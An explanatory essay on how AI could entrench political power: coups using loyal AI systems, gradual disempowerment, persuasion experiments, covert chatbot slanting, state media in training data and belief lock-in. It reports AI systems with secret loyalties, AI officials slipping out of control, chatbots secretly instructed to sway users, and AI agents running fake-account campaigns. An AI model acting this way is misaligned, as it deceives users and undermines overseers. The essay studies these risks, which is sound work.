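Protest is most dangerous to a ruler when the people he relies on stop obeying. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere in the country. The crowd of about 100,000 turned against him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered his security forces to clear the streets, but as protests spread the army refused to keep using force. Soldiers soon arrested and executed him. According to an essay on forty confrontations between dictators and protesters from 1946 to 2014, republished by Saylor Academy, the military ultimately decides whether a regime survives nonviolent mass protest.

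Workers have a similar power to refuse. Levitsky and Way list trade unions among the organisations that undermined dictatorships in Poland, South Africa and South Korea. They also argue that revolutionary regimes are strong partly because they lack independent organisations.

### Rulers misled by their own subordinates

China's Great Leap Forward was the most damaging case of a ruler hearing too little bad news. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged farms into huge communes and demanded enormous increases in grain production. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and those who reported honestly risked punishment for disloyalty.

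Suppose a commune harvests 100 tonnes of grain and needs 65 for food and seed. The state takes 30% of whatever the commune reports. If its officials report 100 tonnes, the state takes 30 and leaves 70, which is enough. If they report 190, the state takes 57 and leaves 43, and people starve. The officials can't easily ask for the grain back without admitting that they lied.

China's government announced a national harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, nearly twice the true figure of about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state collected more grain than in any earlier year and increased its exports. When deliveries fell short of what the inflated figures implied, leaders suspected peasants of hiding grain, and officials searched the peasants' homes for it.

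The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao in July 1959. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed him and began purging others who had voiced doubts, which taught officials to keep exaggerating. Estimates of the deaths from the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million.

False reports contributed to the deaths of millions of people, but the Communist Party stayed in power. A misled ruler endangers his subjects first, and endangers his own rule only if someone can take advantage of his mistakes.

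Accurate reports don't help a ruler who ignores them. Stalin received many intelligence warnings of the 1941 German invasion and refused to prepare for it. Levitsky and Way argue that a shared ideology distorts revolutionary leaders' understanding of the world and leads them to believe that radical strategies will eventually succeed.

Holding power may also worsen a person's judgement. Svolik cites historians who say that Mao listened to interests within the system before 1958 but later overrode them. By then he was also older, and the people around him had more reason to flatter him, so we can't tell from his case whether power, age or flattery changed his judgement.

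Experiments can separate the effects of power on the mind from the effects of bad information, but only for mild and temporary feelings of power. In 2006 the psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues asked some students to recall having power over someone and others to recall being powerless, then had them all draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who recalled having power were nearly three times as likely to draw the E so that it looked backwards to others. But when many laboratories repeated another experiment from the same paper with far more people, they found almost no effect. The evidence that rulers get bad information is much stronger than the evidence that power damages their minds.

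### How AI could remove these limits

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not last because later leaders lost the founders' zeal and because people could see that other countries were freer and richer. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals, and technologies that improve surveillance or extend leaders' lives might solve the problem of succession. He guessed a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more.

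Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a ruler's goals far more reliably than human heirs can. Software can be copied exactly, and comparing many stored copies makes it possible to find and correct errors. They think an institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years unless something outside it intervened. They claim that this lock-in would become technically possible, not that it is likely.

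A small group would first have to take power, and AI might make that easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people and that AI could replace them. It warns of AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

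80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how this could happen in an army that relies on AI. A head of state might have military systems trained to obey him instead of the law. A company might build a hidden loyalty into its AI systems that later systems inherit, or a skilled attacker might hack many systems at once. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader who could do work on that scale with AI would need to persuade far fewer people that the project was right.

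*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that needs no coup or conspiracy. It argues that states and economies serve people tolerably well both because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because states and companies can't function without people. Even a ruler who cares little about citizens needs them to be healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. The paper argues that we rarely notice this dependence because we have never lived without it.

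Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, which gives them money to spend and companies a reason to make what workers want. If AI does most of the work, that income could shrink. The state could get its revenue by taxing AI profits, and would have less to gain from educating citizens or giving them a say. It could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an order with AI, and use surveillance to stop protests before they grow. Citizens might still vote and live comfortably while losing most of their influence.

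Fixing one problem could worsen another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people could afford to live, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

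Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly argues that elites have accepted reforms such as public education partly because they needed workers and soldiers, and that AI could end that need. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and thinks competition policy could do much to prevent it.

### Which causes of collapse would weaken

AI would probably weaken the power of soldiers and workers to refuse orders more than it would weaken any other check on rulers. Ceaușescu fell when his army stopped using force, and machines that reliably followed orders would not have stopped. States funded by oil are the nearest existing comparison, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes. Some Persian Gulf monarchies are among the longest-lasting autocracies, which supports the idea that rulers last longer when they need their citizens less. But Gaddafi had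 oil too, and an uprising still overthrew him. Oil money can pay soldiers but can't replace them, as AI might, so the comparison may understate what AI would change.

This depends on how much human work AI replaces. Carvalho quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who wrote in 2023 that AI did not seem to be advancing enough to cause mass unemployment. AI has advanced a great deal since, so their reassurance carries less weight. But armies and power grids may still need people long after offices no longer do.

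Splits among elites have removed far more dictators than crowds have, and it is less clear that AI would prevent them. AI surveillance could expose plots, and a ruler who needs fewer allies has fewer potential traitors. But he would depend heavily on whoever builds, updates and secures the AI systems. Systems with a secret loyalty to someone else could be used against a dictator as easily as against a democracy, and an engineer who changed who controls the army's machines could quickly carry out a palace coup.

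Succession would still be a problem for similar reasons. AI systems might preserve a dead ruler's instructions perfectly, but his heirs would have to agree to keep the systems running. Someone would also have to decide what the instructions meant in situations he never imagined, unless he had trusted the systems to decide that too.

AI could help rulers avoid being misled by false reports. A government could use it to estimate a harvest from satellite images instead of relying on officials who may lie out of fear or to protect their careers. But a system trained on officials' false figures could repeat them, and one trained to please the ruler might produce the same flattering reports his ministers did. Better information also doesn't help a ruler who ignores it, as Stalin ignored warnings of a German invasion in 1941.

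AI's effect on economic failure is unclear. Faster growth would help rulers who depend on seeming competent, but Carvalho describes a scenario in which the economy shrinks as AI replaces workers.

Rival states remain the most obvious obstacle to permanent rule, because a country can fall behind and lose a war even if its own people are obedient. 80,000 Hours worries that the first developer to automate AI research could pull so far ahead that rivals never catch up, but it also lists reasons this might not happen. Progress could slow and let others close the gap, or competition could give many people access to equally good systems. Most powerful people would also lose out if one group took over, so they have reason to prevent it.

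Rivalry between states limits rulers more than it protects their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect competing states to hand more functions to AI because any state that refused would fall behind. Each government could then stop needing its people, even if none conquered the others.

Leaks could also stop a small group from seizing or keeping power. A conspiracy that needs thousands of helpers will probably include someone who objects and warns the public, and stolen software can give opponents the same tools as the group. Replacing helpers with AI reduces the number of people who could expose the plan, but it does less to prevent theft, because a rival may need only one security flaw to copy the software.

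Unreliable AI systems are a risk for the ruler too. A fault shared by every machine in an army could disable or misdirect all of them at once, whereas a general who misunderstands an order can ask what it means. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI officials would not form their own power bases or challenge authority "if successfully controlled", but a ruler might not learn until too late that his officials were not under control. Such a failure could end his rule without returning any power to his subjects.

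To give a regime even odds of lasting a thousand years, AI would have to remove nearly all of these risks, keeping the chance of collapse below about 0.07% a year. A much smaller reduction could still matter. A median lifespan of 14 years corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 5%, and cutting that risk by four-fifths would raise the median to about 70 years, long enough for the same government to educate three generations.

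## AI that argues people into new opinions

A viewer who hears on the evening news that a wave of bombings is coming can't ask the presenter how anyone knows. If she worries that the detention law would put innocent people in prison, the broadcast can reassure her only if its writers anticipated that worry. A canvasser at her door could answer her, but someone has to pay him, he gets tired, and his knowledge of bombings is limited.

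An AI chatbot can answer each person's own objections, as a canvasser does, while talking to millions of people at once. It can produce statistics and examples on almost any subject within a second, and it stays polite however often someone disagrees. It is also cheaper than a human persuader, who costs £7 for a 14-minute conversation at £30 an hour. A chatbot might write 1,800 words in that conversation, at a cost of a few pence. Reaching a million people would cost £7 million in wages, or tens of thousands of pounds in computing.

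### A contest with champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In these, 6,923 adults took part in 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, which showed how much ratings would have changed without persuasion.

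The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was ordinary people from an online survey site. The second was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a three-week persuasion tournament. The third was debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The fourth was professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The top persuader in each of the three skilled groups won £1,000.

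| Persuaders | Number of people | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI shifted agreement by about 13 points on average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with a person, depending on the group.

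The researchers then invited the debaters back for eight hours of coaching, and 43 came. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they shifted agreement by 9.7 points. The improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. People who talked with a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with AI gave 21.3 pence more. The sums were tiny, though, and the money had come from the researchers minutes earlier.

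### Why AI had the advantage

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. When the researchers made AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Limiting AI in this way also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

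This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but it doesn't show why. A listener who hears more claims may be more likely to hear one that convinces her, or she may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Slowing the AI down also gave people more time to think of objections, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. A citizen who hears 37 claims about bombings in a quarter of an hour can't check them all, and if she judges the case by its length, a dishonest persuader will do as well as an honest one.

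### Who gains from a better persuader

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns might get the best systems first and use them in place of the professional persuaders they now employ. Or everyone might have equal access, and the suppliers could gain power because they decide which positions their systems will argue for. If both sides in the debate over the detention law rely on the same AI company, that company can tilt the debate by making its system argue well for only one side.

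They also see ways AI could spread power and knowledge more widely. A small charity that can't afford canvassers could use AI to compete with richer rivals. And if AI persuades people by giving them information, they may end up knowing more. Much ordinary political advertising is selective or misleading, so a chatbot wouldn't have to be very accurate to improve on it.

That hopeful case depends on the accuracy of the systems, and in the experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. It also depends on competition. A listener who hears the best arguments from both sides may judge better than before, but if a government allowed only its own chatbot, the additional information she got would all come from one side.

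### How long the change lasted

In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

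One conversation changes opinions a lot at first, but only a small change remains later. Nobody knows what many conversations would do. If each one left a change of 1.9 points and these added up, ten would leave a change of 19 points. But if the later conversations only repeated arguments people had already heard, ten might have little more effect than one.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss politics for pay. Most people use chatbots for other things, which limits how often a company or government could slip in an argument unnoticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested hidden influence under more realistic conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

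After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions, and at the end, one of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against each user's view.

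The researchers estimated how each method would have changed votes in a hypothetical ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The true effect of the hidden argument could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the hidden argument probably had a small effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

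The main obstacle was that the chatbot had too few opportunities to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% still hadn't seen a mention.

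The mentions also had little effect when they occurred. Users whose earlier conversations had offered many openings for the subject heard the argument more than twice as often as users with few openings, but their opinions did not change more. In a typical hidden attempt, the chatbot wrote 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect seemed larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening within the previous day, which would fit an influence that fades quickly. That comparison is less reliable because people were not randomly assigned to have such a conversation.

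Users of the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to call it biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also lose more customers and be easier for outside auditors to catch. A government that has banned the alternatives would worry less about losing users.

These results count against the fear that a company could shift public opinion on a policy with one quiet change to its chatbot's instructions. But a hidden slant can still change opinions when the subject does come up. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those users' opinions of social media improved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of hidden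 argument, and more than half of the change remained three weeks later.

A chatbot might also have more chances to promote certain values than to argue for one policy. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, but a chatbot that favoured security over independence could slant its advice that way whenever someone asked about a job, a marriage or a loan. The experiment didn't test this. Velez and colleagues expect that a broad political slant would be easier to detect, because it would change the answers to many different questions.

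### Campaigns that AI already runs

Real influence campaigns have mostly used AI to produce and spread material under false names. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that state-backed groups in Iran and China and two private Israeli firms had used AI to run thousands of fake accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, the operators adapted Chinese AI models that anyone can download to build agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false information about politics. American officials described the campaigns as among the first in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage. The Iranian network posed as American citizens, according to Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026), an Israeli news report.

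One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the country's elections. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the Times that this was defensive research into how people could misuse AI and that the firm doesn't run influence campaigns. He also said the agents had not been very successful at drawing attention to the posts they commented on.

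Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns whose operators used the company's chatbot, Claude. One person in rural Bangladesh generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power. A network of about 70 fake news sites published versions of the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. A commercial operation in Malaysia profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and ran about a thousand fake accounts.

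Few of these campaigns seem to have reached many people. Anthropic found no evidence that the Malaysian accounts had spread their material into real communities, or that the Bangladeshi stories had spread beyond the channels that posted them. Russian state media were better able to reach people because their staff could use Claude to write for outlets that already had audiences, but one post that investigators traced had only about 2,000 views. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common or successful such campaigns are.

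Researchers agree more about the supply of propaganda than about its effects. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, report that AI has made propaganda campaigns faster and larger. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase their quantity and quality, but asks whether they influence public opinion at all.

Counts of views and likes can't settle that, partly because operators fake them. In the Malaysian case, someone asked the system for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The experiments can't settle it either, because a fake account posting a slogan is very different from an AI spending a quarter of an hour answering one person's doubts. The experiments would be a better guide to text conversations with the public, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of political campaigns and covert operations starting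 to hold.

A campaign can also have effects without persuading anyone of its claims. According to the introduction to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), an interview with two researchers at Clemson University, Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. The Clemson team tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as they spread from social media to Google searches. A thousand fake accounts posing as citizens can also mislead people about what others think.

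False stories can also gain credibility if chatbots repeat them. Shortly before the American elections of November 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a fake Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who doubted the video and asked a chatbot about it could have taken the answer as independent confirmation.

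### Opinions, values and the missing experiments

The experiments by Hackenburg's and Velez's teams mostly measured opinions about policies, not deeper values. AI persuaded best when it made many factual claims, so it probably worked largely by changing people's factual beliefs. The donors may likewise have learned how much good a small gift can do, without coming to care more about children. A change also has to last to count as value drift, and most of the measured change disappeared within a year.

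AI may still be able to change people's values. Velez and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which chatbots changed even deeply ingrained prejudices, sometimes with lasting effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which AI changed people's moral stances. A lasting change in prejudice is closer to a change in values than a new opinion on basic income is.

Neither team tested the conditions under which older methods seem to have worked best. Their participants were all adults who could still read newspapers, talk to friends and use other chatbots. The longest exposure was eight weeks. By contrast, China's new politics textbooks reached teenagers for up to three years, and the Rwandan station RTLM seems to have had the most effect in villages with little other news.

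A child who used one government chatbot for homework every day from age ten to eighteen, in a country that blocked all other chatbots, would have far more exposure and far less to compare it with than an American voter. Researchers could hardly assign children to do this, so they would probably have to wait for a natural experiment like the staggered introduction of China's textbooks.

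## Control over the AI systems and feeds that people rely on

A chatbot's owner can influence people without having it argue with them. Someone who asks about the detention law usually wants a quick summary, and the owner has a say in which facts and sources the chatbot uses and which questions it leaves unanswered. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of Americans now get news from chatbots at least sometimes, as do about 15% of news consumers under 25 worldwide.

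### Where an owner or a government can step in

AI companies build a chatbot in stages, and each stage gives someone a way to change its answers. They first train a language model on a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model learns phrases and attitudes from this text as well as facts, so a government that publishes many free articles online can influence a chatbot it doesn't own.

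The company then fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples of the answers the company wants. In February 2024 Google temporarily stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that made no sense.

Standing instructions are text that the company adds to every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The company can change them much faster than it can retrain the model. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission.

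Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site that the Chinese government reportedly controls. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that state media put their articles online for free, while the best newspapers in democracies often charge readers or block AI companies' software.

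A government can also restrict by law what companies' AI systems may produce. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested seven Chinese and ten Western chatbots with false claims that favour China. The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for the Western ones.

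Most of that gap came from Chinese chatbots declining to answer. A refusal leaves a user who doubted a claim no better informed, though it doesn't persuade anyone that the claim is true. If every chatbot a user can access refuses the same questions, she may stop asking them.

### State media in the training data

The best evidence on training data comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports six linked studies. The researchers took about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or promoted, and searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents matched, only 1.64% of the total but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or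 institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other sites where the wording had spread, so a filter that blocked official outlets would miss them.

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of state media in commercial models. They chose 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave each model the first 10 words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the ordinary Chinese web.

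Waight and colleagues tested how scripted news affects a model by training Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and that had seen little Chinese, on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China is a democracy.

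If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers should depend on the language of the question. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and showed them in unlabelled pairs to nine assistants. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they chose that answer about half the time, as they would by chance. Answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party showed the same slant when a language model judged them.

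The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press was, the more the models favoured its government when answering in its language rather than in English. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated this with current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Current models also completed far more of the state media phrases than the older ones had.

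The results could have causes other than propaganda. People who write in Chinese may write more favourably about China than people who write in English, regardless of what their government publishes. The Llama experiment is partial evidence against this explanation, because scripted articles had more effect than ordinary Chinese text. The pattern across countries may also be partly due to a free press in some of them, since newspapers there criticise their own governments and so make answers in those languages less favourable. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, and argue that state control of the media best explains all of them.

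The studies also don't show how much the slant affects readers. Judges picked the more favourable of two answers without recording how much the answers differed, and nobody measured whether users' opinions changed. But readers may be less wary of a slanted answer from a chatbot than of the same words in a party newspaper, because they can't see where the chatbot's slant came from.

A slant that a company deliberately gives its model can be stronger than one the model picks up from its training data. Messing compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both English and Chinese, and some of those answers used stock phrases from state media. This suggests that the developer's choices mattered, although a different mix of training data could also have contributed.

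### How well chatbots resist false claims

Chatbots have done much better when researchers tested them on specific falsehoods. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to write 6,000 questions, some based on documented Kremlin propaganda and some on ordinary news about Ukraine. They put the questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

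In an audit of AI models, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. When the models did present the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time. They sometimes cited the Pravda network, a group of sites with hidden links to the Kremlin, but cited reliable news far more often. Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits exaggerated the problem because those audits used few questions and didn't explain how they chose them.

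A smaller test in August 2026 had similar results. The American broadcaster NPR, with NewsGuard, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot spotted the falsehood in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the AI summaries at the top of search results did less well than the chatbots but still challenged the propaganda most of the time.

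GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a very different result. GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, deliberately tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, which are subjects that mainstream news has hardly covered. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. Greene and Shapiro, by contrast, asked about a war that thousands of journalists cover. The two findings are compatible if chatbots are only as reliable as the reporting they can find.

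The fake video about James Talarico shows how a data void can open during a campaign. It appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, and more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day. There was still no authoritative rebuttal to find the next morning, when Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated the accusation. Google's AI search summary cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations says it isn't clear whether the Russia-linked group behind the video was targeting chatbots or merely benefited from them.

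These audits are consistent with the research on training data, because a chatbot can reject every false story about a bombed monastery and still describe a government in the phrases that government prefers. Chatbots' resistance to false stories also depends on the companies that choose their training methods and sources. An owner who wanted a chatbot to accept one government's claims could change both, and users might not notice.

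### What a feed's ranking changes

Social media reach more people than chatbots do, and about half of American adults get at least some of their news there. Most platforms use an algorithm to choose and order the posts each user sees. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested how X's algorithm affects political attitudes in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. X let users choose between its algorithmic feed and one that showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In summer 2023, the researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people finished the study.

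About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions than those who kept the chronological one. Switching off the algorithm changed almost nothing among people who already used it.

| View or behaviour after seven weeks | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched | Algorithm users who stayed | Algorithm users who switched |
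|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account on X | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the algorithm were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Most of the change seems to have been among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

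The feed's content helps explain this. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts but only 3% more liberal ones. It also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Users who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, and someone who follows such an account keeps seeing its posts after she turns the algorithm off. This may be why turning it off had no effect, and why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which only switched algorithms off, found no political effects.

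The people who had chosen a chronological feed may have been easier to influence. They were slightly older and better educated. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but personality could still matter. The group included only about 1,200 people, so the estimates are less precise than the size of the full sample would suggest.

Giving crime a higher priority is closer to a change in values than thinking less of a foreign president. But users who see more posts about crime may give it a higher priority only because they think there is more of it. The experiment found no change in which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. But Gauthier and colleagues cite another study in which researchers changed how partisans felt about each other by moving hostile posts up or down X's feed.

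The study also does not show that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted this result. The algorithm promotes posts that attract likes and comments, and earlier research found that it favoured right-wing content years before he bought the platform. A company can shift users' politics even if it ranks posts only to keep them scrolling.

### When people and models learn from each other

Chatbots could also change beliefs without anyone choosing the change. Models learn from what people write and which answers people prefer, and people learn from models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually lead a population to a false belief that it holds with great confidence and can hardly revise. This lock-in of beliefs does not require a ruler to seize power.

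In the paper's mathematical model, *n* people and one AI system all try to estimate the same unknown number, such as how many bombings the country suffers in a typical year. In every round, each makes an independent measurement that is right on average but contains random error. Each keeps a running average of their own measurements and becomes more confident in it with every new measurement.

Each person then combines her own evidence with what the AI told her in the previous round:

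new confidence = own evidence + *λ*₂ × AI's confidence

new estimate = (own evidence × own average + *λ*₂ × AI's confidence × AI's estimate) / new confidence

Here *λ*₂ is how much people trust the AI. At 1, a person takes the AI's confidence at face value, and at 0.2 she counts only a fifth of it. The AI updates in the same way, adding up what all *n* people told it, with each person's input weighted by *λ*₁.

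People and AI systems treat each other's opinions as new evidence, even when those opinions repeat their own. For example, a woman tells an AI that she expects ten bombings. The AI includes her opinion in its answer, and the next time she asks, she takes that answer as independent support for her view. She then reports greater confidence, and the AI learns from her report even though it contains no new evidence.

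Every two rounds, borrowed confidence passes from people to the AI and back, and is multiplied by *nλ*₁*λ*₂. If that number is below 1, the borrowed confidence shrinks, new measurements outweigh it, and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If the number is above 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence grows by only one measurement per person per round. Qiu and colleagues prove that in that case the group's final estimate is certain to be wrong.

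The table works this out for 100 people and one AI. Confidence is the number of independent measurements that would justify it.

| Round | Measurements everyone has made so far | Each person's confidence if trust is 0.05 | Each person's confidence if trust is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 505 | 6 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 13 | 1,019 |
| 20 | 2,020 | 27 | 1,048,567 |

With trust of 0.05 in both directions, the multiplier is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, and people stay sensibly cautious. With trust of 0.2, the multiplier is 4, and by round ten each person is more confident than all the measurements in the country could justify. By round twenty, their confidence is about 500 times what those measurements could justify. Early measurements carry the most weight because they have gone round the loop most often. A measurement made two rounds later has only about a quarter of the weight, and new evidence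 soon makes no difference.

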